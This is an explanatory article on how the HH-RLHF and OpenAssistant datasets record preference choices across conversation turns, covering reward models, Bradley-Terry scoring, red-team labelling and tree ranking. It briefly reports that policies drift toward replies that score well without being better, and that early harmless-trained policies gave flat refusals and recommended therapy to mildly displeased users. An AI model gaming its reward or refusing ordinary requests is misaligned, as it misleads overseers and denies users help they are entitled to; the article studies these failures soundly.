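# Turn-by-turn preference choices in HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant, and what they say about earlier turns

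## Preferences, histories and branch points in a conversation

A preference dataset is a collection of choices between texts. In the simplest kind, a person reads a question and two answers and marks the better one. Developers of assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train their models on large numbers of these choices so that the models learn to write replies that people prefer. Conversations make this harder because a reply affects what the user writes next, and a poor reply at the second turn may do most of its damage at the sixth.

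Two public datasets, HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant, record the choices raters made at successive turns of the same conversation. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected HH-RLHF. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) introduced the OpenAssistant dataset, the work of more than 13,000 volunteers. Whether these choices also show where a conversation should have gone at earlier turns depends on what the raters saw when they chose.

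### From comparisons to an assistant

The usual way to train a model on preference choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Nobody can write a formula for a good reply, but it is far easier for both people and models to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Lambert considers this difference a core reason why preference data works so well.

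People first compare replies to the same prompt. Developers then train a separate model, called a reward model (a preference model in Anthropic's paper), to give replies numerical scores, so that the replies people preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Finally, developers have the assistant answer a large set of prompts, score each answer with the reward model, and adjust the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. In this last stage, researchers call the assistant a policy, meaning a rule that assigns each conversation so far a probability distribution over possible replies. Bai and colleagues ran this stage on 137,000 prompts from their comparison data and another 369,000 that a language model had written.

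The reward model is only a stand-in for the raters, and a policy can drift towards replies that score well without being any better. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty from the score:

total reward = reward model's score − λ · D(policy ‖ starting policy)

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from where they began, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Bai and colleagues set λ at 0.001 and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary. They did find the drift, though. They split their comparisons into halves, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two models while scoring it with both. The scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for training scored the policy higher than the other did.

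Preference comparisons are now one part of training among several. Tülu 3, an open training recipe that Lambert describes, uses a million examples of following instructions, then about a million preference pairs, and then some ten thousand prompts whose answers a program can check. Reasoning models get much of their training from checkable problems, and 2026 recipes often train specialist models first and then distil them into one.

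In standard RLHF, an episode consists of one fixed prompt and one reply. As Lambert points out, the model's reply does not determine the next prompt. The prompt can be a long conversation, since developers can cut a dialogue into many training prompts that each end at a different turn, but each episode still ends with the model's reply.

### A question about a rental deposit

Suppose a user writes that a landlord has kept the deposit on a flat, and asks how to get it back. Reply A gives general steps: check the lease, send the landlord a dated letter asking for the money, and go to a small claims court if the landlord still doesn't pay. Reply B asks which country the user lives in, because the rules differ.

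Each conversation then continues for one more exchange. After reply A, the user says that the letter went out two weeks ago and that the landlord is keeping the money for cleaning. The assistant describes how to prepare a small claim. After reply B, the user answers "Scotland". The assistant says that the landlord should have lodged the deposit with an approved scheme, and explains how to apply to the scheme's free dispute service. The user is the same person in both conversations and lives in Scotland, where disputes between private tenants and landlords go to a tribunal, so the small-claim advice after reply A is poor.

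Either reply could have led to a different ending. After reply A, the user might have mentioned Scotland unprompted, and the assistant could have given the better advice one turn later. Reply B's question might have annoyed the user into closing the window.

Some terms make it easier to talk about cases like this. The *history* of a reply is everything that the two sides have said before it, including the latest user message. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of research on long conversations with language models, write it as

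h_t = (q_1, r_1, q_2, r_2, …, q_t)

where each q is a user message, together with any other material the model has to hand, and each r is a reply. When the assistant first speaks in the deposit conversation, the history is just the user's question. A *branch point* is a place in a conversation where two or more assistant replies to the same history exist, and those replies are *siblings*. Replies A and B are siblings. The *continued reply* is the one from which the conversation goes on, and the turns that follow a reply are its *continuation*. In the example both siblings have a continuation, which is a luxury: if a conversation goes on from A alone, B is left as a reply to which nobody ever responded.

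The assistant's next two messages, one about the small claim and one about the deposit scheme, are at the same position in the conversation. They are not siblings, because one answers a user who has complained about a cleaning charge and the other answers a user who has just named a country. A rater who preferred the message about the scheme would be comparing the histories as well as the replies.

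### The Bradley-Terry formula

To train a reward model on choices, developers need some rule that connects scores with choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It also works for sports teams and wines. Write s for the history, y and y′ for two sibling replies, and r(s, y) for the score of reply y after history s. Then

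P(y preferred to y′ | s) = σ(r(s, y) − r(s, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The predicted preference between two replies depends only on the difference in their scores, which the logistic function σ turns into a probability. If the reward model scores reply A at 1.2 and reply B at 0.7, the difference is 0.5, and σ(0.5) = 1 / (1 + 0.61) = 0.62. So the model predicts that 62 raters in 100 would choose A. Equal scores would give an even split, and a difference of 2 would give 88 in 100.

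Training uses the rule in reverse, to infer scores from observed choices. It adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, in practice by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each choice. If the rater picked A, the loss on this pair is −ln 0.62, or about 0.48, and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the rater picked B, the loss is about 0.97, and training makes a larger change in the opposite direction.

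The logistic curve is an assumption about how people choose, and it could be wrong. Bai and colleagues checked it by sorting held-out comparisons by score difference and counting how often raters had chosen the higher-scoring reply. The counts followed the curve very closely for their reward models trained on helpfulness data alone. When they trained models on helpfulness and harmlessness data together, raters had chosen the higher-scoring reply slightly more often than the curve predicted. A score difference of 0.5 therefore corresponded to roughly the preference rate that the formula implies, at least for replies like those in the training data. The reward models became less reliable at the high scores that a policy reaches late in training.

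A reply with a high probability of being chosen may still be poor. The chosen answer is better than the alternatives shown, as Lambert notes, but all the answers may be wrong. Reply A would probably have lost to a reply that named the Scottish scheme outright.

The formula also doesn't require the two items to be single replies. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a method for training reward models on longer stretches of dialogue, uses it to compare two entire conversations. The meaning of the scores depends on what raters compared.

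### Two questions for the same rater

In the deposit example, a rater could be asked to compare either replies or finished conversations. In a *shared-history comparison*, the rater judges sibling replies on those replies alone, not on what follows them. In a *whole-conversation comparison*, the rater judges two finished conversations, which may have diverged at an early turn.

The answers can differ. Reply A gives the user something to do today and reply B gives nothing yet, so a rater who sees only the two replies could reasonably prefer A. After reading both conversations to the end, the same rater would find that A had led to the wrong court and B to a free dispute service, and would probably switch. A rater who knows some tenancy law might foresee this and choose B straight away, but that choice rests on a guess about the continuation, and someone who later reads "B preferred to A" can't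 tell that the rater was guessing.

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly this case to argue for comparing whole conversations. A chatbot should normally answer a query directly, but asking for details may be better when it lacks the information to answer well, and a rater can hardly tell which is better without seeing how the conversation continues. The paper's other example is a seller whose opening price looks far too high but may turn out to be sensible bargaining. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests that shared-history comparisons have affected real assistants. Raters who see only the next turn may favour a complete answer that presumes what the user meant over a clarifying question, and models then learn to presume. For example,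 when a query contained the word "football", GPT-4 and Gemini each assumed one meaning and answered accordingly.

It seems hard to dispute that the two questions can have different answers. The claim about cause is weaker, and Zhang and colleagues themselves call it speculation. Two models failed to ask about football, which shows that the habit exists, but it could have come from other parts of their training.

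Comparing two long conversations that may differ subtly at several turns takes a rater much more time than comparing two replies. *MUSIC* gives this as the reason why widely used datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs, or of longer conversations that differ only in the final turn. *InterMT* (2025), a dataset of conversations that mix text and images, includes human feedback on both single turns and whole conversations. The paper reports that modelling turn-level preferences generally captured human values better than modelling conversation-level preferences directly. Conversations with images may be a special case, but the result is a reason not to assume that judgements of whole conversations always make for better training.

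HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant both record which reply people preferred at a given point in a conversation. In HH-RLHF, a crowdworker chats with a model, sees two possible replies at each model turn, and chooses one, and the conversation continues from that reply. In OpenAssistant, volunteers write the messages on both sides, and one message can receive several replies, so a conversation grows into a tree. Volunteers also rank the assistant replies to the same message.

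Both datasets are old for the field, but they remain reference designs. Lambert still uses Anthropic's interface as the opening example of how to collect preferences and calls the work behind it "early and foundational", and *MUSIC*, from the end of 2025, counts HH-RLHF among the widely used datasets. OpenAssistant's tree, which anyone can download, keeps several answers to one message and any conversations that continued from them. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

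## How HH-RLHF records a chain of choices

### One session

A crowdworker on the helpfulness task types a request of their own into a chat window. The workers' instructions, which the GitHub user jareddk posted in *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*, include sample tasks such as explaining a convoluted contract, fixing a bug and comforting a parent whose daughter has left for college. Two replies appear, marked A and B. The worker clicks a button to show which is more helpful and honest, and by how much, then writes the next message in answer to the preferred reply. The process then repeats with two new replies, and a conversation typically yields about four comparisons.

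The scale has eight positions, according to Lambert, so it has no central button for a tie. A worker who can't decide clicks one of the small buttons in the middle. In longer instructions, Bai and colleagues told workers to use these buttons especially when both replies had serious problems, to avoid teaching the assistant bad behaviour.

The rater is also the user. If a worker asks about a rental deposit and picks the reply that asks where they live, they then type the answer, "Scotland", themselves. Unlike an outside rater, they know what they wanted and whether they got it. They can also guess where a reply will lead, since they will write the answer to it. The longer instructions encouraged this by telling workers to ask themselves whether a reply was a reasonable attempt to help, or to draw out information that would make it easier to help later in the conversation. But the instructions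 marked down a sample reply that asked a user with a new dog and a cat to describe the animals in more detail, because the assistant didn't need the description.

Some choices in HH-RLHF already reflect a worker's prediction of how the conversation would continue, so the concern that raters who see only the next turn will undervalue clarifying questions applies less cleanly here. But the dataset doesn't show whether a worker chose a response because they expected it to lead to a better third turn or just because they liked the wording.

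Lambert, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, also questions whether the person who writes the prompt should rate the replies, because people may reward an assistant for agreeing with them. But splitting the roles is hard in a live conversation, since the user would have to wait at every turn for someone else to choose.

The users were also unusual. Bai and colleagues recruited mainly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, found that roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data, and kept workers based on how varied and sophisticated their writing was. Mechanical Turk paid by the task, which encouraged quick conversations. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to identify which of seven datasets a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It correctly identified 86% of the HH-RLHF conversations,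 the highest rate of the seven. They also trained models to imitate the users in each dataset, and the one trained on HH-RLHF was the worst at predicting user messages from each of the other datasets. The continuations in HH-RLHF are therefore evidence of how paid workers who had to invent a task respond to a reply, and people with a real problem, such as a deposit to recover, may respond differently.

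### Three rounds of collection

Bai and colleagues collected the data in three rounds, with better models writing the replies each time.

| Round | Models that wrote the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A model trained to behave as if it had sample conversations with a good assistant in front of it | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same kind of model, usually writing 16 replies, from which a reward model picked the best to show | 52,000 | 2,000 |
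| Online | A series of models trained with RLHF, updated about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | none |

That makes about 162,000 comparisons, or roughly 40,000 conversations at four comparisons each. The two replies at a turn could come from the same model or from two different ones.

Red-team conversations, in which workers tried to provoke bad behaviour, were probably shorter. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) counted 17,739 attacks on the model whose comparisons trained their harmlessness scorer, and most of their conversations lasted one to four turns. If those attacks produced the 42,000 red-team comparisons in the base round, each attack produced about 2.4 comparisons on average.

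### Continuing from the worse reply

In the red-team task, workers tried to make the assistant say obnoxious, offensive or harmful things. They again saw two replies at each turn, but they picked the *more* harmful one and continued the conversation from it. Ganguli and colleagues give two reasons for this rule. Two replies per turn gave workers twice as many chances to get a harmful one, and developers could use the choices to train a reward model to score the less harmful reply higher.

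A helpfulness conversation therefore tends to improve as it goes on, and a red-team conversation tends to get worse. From the second turn onwards, every red-team history contains the worse of two replies, so a model learns from the comparisons what to avoid but very little about what a good answer would be. Bai and colleagues wanted models to practise what they nicknamed "hostage negotiation", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it. But a flat refusal was much easier to learn and scored well, and some of their early policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. They partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They recommended that anyone training a harmless assistant have users mostly choose the replies that improve the conversation, rather than the worse ones.

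This diagnosis is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The same group gave a somewhat different account a few months later in *Constitutional AI* (2022). There they thought the main cause was probably that workers had judged only harmlessness, so evasive answers weren't penalized. A footnote gives the rule of picking the more harmful reply as another possible cause. Under the opposite rule, used in early versions of the experiment, workers had to provoke harm and then choose the *least* harmful reply, and they sometimes got confused and made mistakes.

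The rule also matters to anyone who wants to know where a conversation could have gone better. Workers abandoned the reply they thought worse in the helpfulness data, but the milder one in the red-team data. Because red-team conversations continue from the more harmful reply, the data doesn't show whether the milder reply would have ended the attack.

### The labels "chosen" and "rejected"

Each row of the public release holds two transcripts, labelled "chosen" and "rejected". In the helpfulness data, the "chosen" reply is the one the worker picked and continued the conversation from.

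*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), an outside audit of the dataset, says that "chosen" marks the less harmful reply in the red-team data. This suits reward model training, because the model should score harmless replies higher. But workers had clicked on the more harmful reply and continued from that one, so the continued reply should be labeled "rejected". Anyone with the data can check this by taking a short red-team row and finding a longer one that begins with the same conversation. The longer row's history should contain the reply marked "rejected" in the shorter row.

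This is easy to get wrong. Suh and Chang, for example, treat the "chosen" transcript as the conversation throughout. This barely affects their results on user text, because the user messages are the same in both transcripts, but it means that the last reply in a red-team transcript is one the worker didn't continue from.

The "chosen" reply is also not always a good one. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the "chosen" red-team conversations and judged 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the assistant declined for safety reasons or explained the harm. In 43.7%, the "chosen" reply was itself harmful and was chosen only because the other was worse. The remaining 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed in some way, for instance by producing nonsense or repeating the question. This last group also includes replies that asked for more information, some of which may have been sensible.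 Even so, in a large share of red-team conversations, the "chosen" branch does not show how the conversation should have gone.

### Putting a conversation back together

HH-RLHF is released as separate comparisons, but most of a chain should be recoverable. *Leftover Lunch* (2023), a paper on training language models from fixed datasets, counts about 170,000 instances in four subsets, one of which is red-team data. Suh and Chang count exactly 169,352 raw records. That is close to the number of comparisons in Bai and colleagues' paper and about four times the likely number of conversations. A conversation with four comparisons should therefore appear as four rows of increasing length.

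The history at each branch point is easy to find. A script by Hugging Face (2024), which hosts the dataset, compares the two transcripts of a helpfulness row character by character and keeps their shared opening. If both replies start with the same words, the shared opening includes those words too, so the script cuts back to the last marker that opens an assistant's turn. The text before that marker is the history, and the text after it in each transcript is one of the two sibling replies.

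To link the rows, write h_t for the history at turn t, r_t for the continued reply and q_(t+1) for the user's next message. Then

h_(t+1) = (h_t, r_t, q_(t+1))

The history in the row for turn 3 begins with one of the two full transcripts in the row for turn 2. To trace the chain back, a researcher can start from the longest transcript, cut off the last exchange, look for a row with that shorter history, and repeat until only the user's first message is left. The matching transcript should be the "chosen" one in the helpfulness data and the "rejected" one in the red-team data. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many full chains this recovers.

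The recorded chain will have gaps, because Bai and colleagues kept a comparison only if the worker had expressed more than the weakest available preference. The conversation continued either way. Suppose a worker expresses only the weakest preference at turn 2 and makes clear choices at turns 1, 3 and 4. The row for turn 2 is missing, but the reply that continued the conversation still appears in the later rows' histories, so only the other reply is lost. If the weak choice comes at the last turn, the whole final exchange is lost, because no later row contains it.

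The missing comparisons aren't a random sample. Workers used the middle buttons when two replies seemed about equally good, so the choice of path at those points was nearly arbitrary. These points may be the most interesting for studying how conversations diverge, because if one reply led to a much better conversation than the other, the difference would have come from the continuation and not from anything the worker could see at the time. Workers also used the middle buttons when both replies were bad, so the release probably under-represents moments when a conversation had no good way forward.

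Two smaller losses come from how the developers stored the choices. They treated every comparison they kept as a win for one side, so the training data doesn't distinguish a slight preference from an overwhelming one. During the online round, workers hired through the freelance platform Upwork could also rewrite one of the replies. The developers then stored the rewritten reply and its original as the pair, instead of the models' two replies. This affected less than 10% of the online data.

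### Branch points nobody visited

Even a perfectly rebuilt chain is a single path through a tree. Suppose a conversation has four assistant turns with two replies at each, and ignore the fact that a user might answer the same reply in different ways. The first turn is one branch point. Each of its two replies would lead to a branch point at the second turn, which gives two, and the third and fourth turns add four and eight. The total is

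1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 2⁴ − 1 = 15

The worker visits four of these points and leaves eleven unvisited. Seven of the eleven follow the reply rejected at the first turn, three follow the reply rejected at the second, and one follows the reply rejected at the third. The fourth choice leaves no points unvisited, because the conversation ends there whichever reply the worker picks.

The same tree has sixteen possible endings. The worker sees two of them, which differ only in the final reply. The data are therefore most complete for the last decision, where a mistake has the least time to affect the conversation, and least complete for the first. This gap grows quickly with the length of the conversation. With six turns, there are 63 branch points, and the worker visits six. Of the 57 unvisited ones, 31 follow the reply rejected at the first turn.

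This count stays the same when a model replaces the worker. *DiscoverLLM* (2026), which aims to help users work out what they want, generates training conversations with a simulated user. At each turn, it continues from the higher-ranked reply and keeps the other only as the rejected reply in a preference pair.

In the helpfulness data, every unvisited point comes after a reply that the worker liked less. Many of those replies were presumably just worse, so some unvisited points would not be worth exploring. But the data don't distinguish a worker who chose confidently and wrongly at the first turn from one who chose well.

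### Predicting the choices

Bai and colleagues checked how often their reward models picked the same reply as the worker at each turn of a conversation. The models were somewhat more accurate at the first turn, and their accuracy was nearly constant after that. Longer histories don't seem to make the worker's choice much harder to predict, at least at the lengths in this dataset.

That result is reassuring for anyone who trains on the later rows, with two qualifications. The filter had already removed the near-ties, which are the hardest choices to predict, so accuracy would probably be lower on everything the workers clicked. Conversations that reach a fifth or sixth turn may also differ from those that end early, in which case two changes could cancel out and leave the line flat.

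Flat accuracy also gives no information about earlier mistakes. In each test item, the model predicts which of two replies a worker preferred after a given history. No item compares the fourth turn of one conversation with the fourth turn that would have followed from the other first reply. A reward model could predict the worker's choice perfectly at every turn without helping to decide whether the assistant should have asked about Scotland at the start.

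The workers' choices also depended rather heavily on personal judgment. When Anthropic researchers judged about 320 of the comparisons, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Bai and colleagues call this agreement poor by the standards of similar projects. They suspect the sample was unusually hard, because their reward models also did several points worse on it than on the full test set. With only 320 items, the sampling error is about five points either way.

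The figure doesn't show that either group chose badly. Suppose that each comparison has a right answer and that researchers and workers find it independently, with the same probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.63

which gives p ≈ 0.75. On that assumption each group was right about three times in four. There may not always be a right answer, though. The worker was judging replies to a question they had asked, while the researcher was reading over someone else's shoulder, and the two could reasonably want different things.

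Disagreement between raters compounds over a chain of choices. If raters agree 63% of the time at each turn, independently of the other turns, the chance that a second person would make the same choice at all four turns is 0.63⁴, or about 16%. The independence assumption is crude, and the sample may have been harder than average, but the recorded path still depends a good deal on who the rater was.

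Judging whole conversations didn't give a cleaner signal. Bai and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to review one another's conversations, rating each choice between replies and the overall quality. Agreement between reviewers and the workers who had the conversations was a poor guide to a conversation's quality. Workers who took on difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores because the replies were harder to choose between.

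### Win rates between models

Bai and colleagues also used the interface to compare finished models, and it would be easy to read those results as verdicts on whole conversations. They report them as Elo scores, the rating system familiar from chess. If model X has a rating D points above model Y's, the expected share of comparisons that X wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units. One point of reward-model score corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

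In these tests, a worker talks to two models at once. At every turn, each model writes one reply to the same history, the worker picks one, and the developers count a win for the model that wrote it. Because the conversation continues from the preferred reply, the history soon contains replies from both models. By the third turn, model X may be answering a message that the user wrote in response to model Y. Anthropic had used the same arrangement a few months earlier in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021).

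Suppose model X tends to ask a useful question first and model Y tends to answer straight away. If the worker with the deposit problem prefers X's question and replies "Scotland", both models have the user's location in their history, and Y can win the next turn using information that X's question obtained. If the worker prefers Y's general advice, X's question is dropped and X has to continue from Y's advice. Because the two models share a history throughout, the win rate measures how often workers prefer a model's next reply, not how well the model conducts a whole conversation. A first-turn win for Y's advice counts as much as any other win, even if the advice sends the user to the wrong court.

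## How OpenAssistant grows and ranks a tree of messages

OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote conversations one message at a time. On the project's website, a volunteer took a small task, such as answering a stranger's question about chess, and then moved on to another. Someone else wrote the next message. Kilcher and colleagues divided the work this way partly so that the project would lose only one message if a volunteer left halfway. It also meant nobody had to pick one reply to continue from, whereas HH-RLHF workers do.

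### From prompt to export

A tree starts with a prompt, the user's first message. Writing prompts was popular, so the project ran a lottery to decide which ones would grow into trees. Volunteers also reviewed each prompt, since dozens of later tasks might depend on it. If they found a prompt to be spam or otherwise unsuitable, the project abandoned its tree.

While a tree grew, volunteers did three kinds of task on the website. Some wrote a reply as the assistant, which often required research. Some wrote the next message as the user, a role the project calls the "prompter", and could ask for clarification, pose a follow-up question or change the direction of the conversation. Others rated the quality of messages that other people had written. Finally, volunteers ranked the sibling replies, the project merged their rankings into one order, and the tree was ready for release. Kilcher and colleagues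 call a path from the prompt to any later message a *thread*, and it reads like an ordinary conversation.

Different volunteers may write the user's messages in such a thread. Suppose the volunteer who asks about the rental deposit lives in Scotland but doesn't mention it. If a reply asks where they live, a different volunteer probably answers, and may well type "Germany". The project's guidelines asked volunteers to consider the earlier messages and write a sensible follow-up, which helps keep a thread coherent, but a later volunteer can't know a fact that the first one never wrote down.

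People also wrote most of the assistant's replies. Models wrote only 8,576 of the 161,443 messages in the first release. OpenAssistant's rankers therefore mostly compared human-written replies, whereas HH-RLHF workers compared model outputs. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that ranking human-written replies is one reason reinforcement learning improved their models less consistently than it had improved OpenAI's InstructGPT, for which raters ranked the model's own replies.

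The website awarded volunteers points for each task, and an assistant reply earned its writer many more if other volunteers later ranked it highly. This gave writers a reason to produce replies that compared well with their siblings, regardless of how the conversation continued.

### When ranking starts

Kilcher and colleagues list ranking among the tasks that volunteers did while a tree was growing. Read literally, their description would allow volunteers to rank two early replies and the website to continue from the higher-ranked one, much as in HH-RLHF.

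The project's technical documents indicate a different order, in which ranking follows growing. LAION, the nonprofit that hosted the project's documentation, lists "growing", "ranking", "ready for scoring" and "ready for export" as separate tree states in *Get Message Tree State*, a reference page for programmers. LAION's guide for new developers, *Introduction to Open Assistant for developers*, presents ranking as a second step, in which people order the answers that others created in the first. OpenAssistant's data card for the second release, *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, counts 3,102 trees as growing and 20 as ranking. Trees could also wait in a backlog for rankers.

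These documents are consistent with one another, and the paper's sentence is probably a loose summary. Ranking started after a tree had stopped growing, so rankings can't have determined which replies were continued.

The published settings support this. When the website chose a message for volunteers to answer, it favored messages with fewer than two replies, and rank does not appear in any of the settings.

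Quality did affect growth in other ways. Three volunteers reviewed each reply, which needed an acceptance score of at least 0.6 to pass. Moderators could also delete a message, which meant deleting everything below it. Volunteers could skip a message, and if more than 25 did so, the website halted the tree. The replies with continuations are therefore not a random sample of everything volunteers wrote. But a reply that passed review could have a continuation even if it later ranked last, and nothing in the documents suggests that the website made continuations less likely for such replies.

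### What the ranker sees

The ranking page shows the conversation up to a user message, with two or more replies to that message below it. The volunteer drags the replies into order, best first, and can also mark all of them as factually incorrect. In its task instructions, *Ranking assistant replies*, LAION asked volunteers to compare every reply with the others, not just pick out the best and the worst.

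The page shows nothing that comes after the replies. The ranking record format in LAION's *Data Schemas* also ends with the replies, listed in order of preference after the thread that precedes them. So each ranking is a set of shared-history comparisons, and a ranking of k replies gives k(k − 1)/2 of them.

This is a little odd given when ranking happened. If a tree had finished growing by the time volunteers ranked its first replies, the continuations of those replies were already in the database, and the website could have displayed them. HH-RLHF workers could not have been shown any later text, because none existed yet when they chose between replies.

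Kilcher and colleagues told volunteers ranking replies to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first, and to mark down replies that lacked necessary warnings, were hard to read, or buried the answer in superfluous detail. Volunteers were to rank a reply that admitted to not knowing below a correct answer and above a wrong one, and to ignore length and their own beliefs. No ranking rule covered how a reply would affect the rest of the conversation.

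The rules for writing replies partly made up for that, since rankers also had to judge how well each reply followed the guidelines. Writers were supposed to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and not to answer it if the answer might be wrong if the request meant something else. They could ask for personal information only if it was relevant and wouldn't identify the user, and the guidelines give country of residence as an acceptable example. So a conscientious ranker had good reason to place reply B, which asks where the user lives, above reply A's general advice about the deposit. But rankers also had to consider which reply best satisfied the request, and writers were told not to dodge questions, so another conscientious ranker could have chosen A.

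The project's early design slides, OpenAssistant's *Data Collection MVP*, use a case like this to illustrate ranking. A user who is learning chess asks for the best move. One reply asks for the state of the game, another is "e4", and the third begins "It depends". The slides give no correct order, and "e4" is a good answer if the game hasn't started.

### Merging the rankings

Volunteers disagreed, so the project collected at least three rankings of each set of siblings and merged them. It used a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method that Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987.

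In the paper's example, which uses different letters, three volunteers rank replies X, Y and Z. Two of them give the order X, Y, Z and the third gives Y, X, Z. The method first counts the votes for each pair:

- X over Z: 3 to 0
- Y over Z: 3 to 0
- X over Y: 2 to 1

It then takes the preferences from strongest to weakest and draws an arrow from the preferred reply to the other. Here that gives X → Z, Y → Z and X → Y. The one vote for Y over X comes last, and the method skips it because an arrow from Y to X would close a loop. To read off the final order, it looks for a reply with no arrow pointing at it, which is X, removes X and repeats. Y comes next, then Z. (Kilcher and colleagues explain this last step by saying that such a reply is "not preferred over any other item", which is backwards. Nothing else is preferred over *it*.)

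The release includes each reply's rank in the merged order. The most preferred reply has rank 0, according to an early version of the data card (OpenAssistant, 2023), so X, Y and Z would have ranks 0, 1 and 2. The list of fields doesn't include vote counts, so readers can't tell from the ranks alone that all three volunteers put X above Z while one preferred Y to X.

The published settings allow two replies per message. With two replies and three volunteers, ranked pairs is a majority vote, and the loop rule isn't needed because a loop requires at least three replies.

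With three replies, a loop is possible. If three volunteers rank the replies X, Y, Z, then Y, Z, X, and then Z, X, Y, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by 2 to 1. The method is supposed to drop the weakest link, but all three are equally weak, so the result depends on how the software breaks ties. Every loop with three volunteers and three replies has these same margins. If all three volunteers preferred X to Y, and two of them preferred Y to Z, those two would also prefer X to Z, so Z couldn't beat X. More volunteers per ranking would have given the method more data but taken more of the volunteers' time.

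The merged order also reflects who contributed. In a survey of 270 contributors, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26. A small number of people did a large share of the work.

### Two releases

The project published its data twice. The first release runs to April 2023 and the second to November of that year.

| | First release | Second release |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 161,443 | 208,584 |
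| All trees | 66,497 | 70,642 |
| Prompts still waiting in the lottery | 52,159 | 44,550 |
| Trees ready for export | 10,364 | 13,854 |
| Messages in those trees | 88,838 | 135,174 |

The total number of trees in the first release is misleading because more than three quarters of them are a single prompt that nobody had answered. Kilcher and colleagues count 10,968 trees as complete, with 92,365 messages between them. The file of complete trees that OpenAssistant offers for training has only 10,364, because it leaves out spam and deleted messages. Deleting a prompt also deletes everything below it, so some whole trees would have been removed.

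The second release has only 6% more trees than the first, but a third more finished trees, which together contain about 50% more messages. Between releases, volunteers mostly built on prompts the project already had. According to its description, the file of finished trees excludes deleted messages, but the accompanying statistics count 4,376 of them. Anyone rebuilding threads from this file should check the field that marks deletions, because a deleted reply may have been one of the alternatives at a branch point.

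### A tree of nine messages

The published settings include a target of nine messages per tree, up to two replies to any message, and one user message after each assistant reply. A full tree on the deposit question would look like this:

```
The user asks about the deposit
├── Reply A: general advice
│   └── User message after A
│       ├── Reply A1
│       └── Reply A2
└── Reply B: asks where the user lives
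    └── User message after B
        ├── Reply B1
        └── Reply B2
```

Volunteers rank the siblings at each of the tree's three branch points: A against B, A1 against A2, and B1 against B2. The tree also has four finished threads, one for each reply at the bottom, which make six possible pairs.

Volunteers' rankings cover two of those pairs. The threads ending in A1 and A2 are identical up to the last reply, so ranking A1 against A2 amounts to comparing the two conversations. The same is true of B1 and B2. Volunteers never compared the threads in the other four pairs (A1 with B1, A1 with B2, A2 with B1, and A2 with B2), which split at the first reply. They did rank A against B, but based only on those two replies.

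Continuing from both replies at every branch point quickly increases the number of messages needed. Suppose a conversation has T assistant turns, with two replies at each. A chain like those in HH-RLHF needs one user message and two replies per turn, or 3T messages. A full tree needs 3(2^T − 1). At two turns, the chain needs six messages and the tree needs nine. At four turns, the typical length in HH-RLHF, they need 12 and 45. OpenAssistant's target of nine messages is enough to continue both first replies, but only for one more assistant turn.

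Nine messages would also be enough for a chain of three turns. The settings allow a depth of five, which just fits such a chain if the prompt counts as depth zero. So a tree could reach its target size while one of its first replies never got an answer. It would still have four threads, but one would stop after the first reply and another after the second.

Real trees vary a good deal. Kilcher and colleagues changed the settings during collection, and the website stored the target size, maximum depth and number of replies separately for each tree. Complete trees in the first release average about 8.4 messages and finished trees in the second about 9.8, so not every tree had nine messages.

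The example in OpenAssistant's data-format guide has ten messages. The user asks why we can't divide by zero and gets two replies. The user follows up once on each reply. The first follow-up gets two assistant replies and the second gets three, which makes five threads and ten pairs of threads. Rankings of the last replies cover four of these pairs, one from the group of two and three from the group of three. In the other six pairs, the threads split at the first reply.

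Kilcher and colleagues don't report how many trees continue both first replies. A researcher could count them from the released files, where every message includes the ID of the message it responds to. This would mean finding messages with at least two assistant replies, following each reply down the tree, and counting the cases where two or more of them lead to a later assistant reply.

### Comparisons nobody asked for and text nobody wrote

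Nobody asked for the four missing comparisons in the nine-message tree, but all the text needed to make them exists. A researcher could show a new rater the thread that ends in A1 and the one that ends in B1, and ask which conversation went better. The data has an open licence, so this is still possible even though the project has ended. In *OpenAssistant is Completed*, Willison relays the founders' explanation that they could no longer justify running the infrastructure and the moderation teams.

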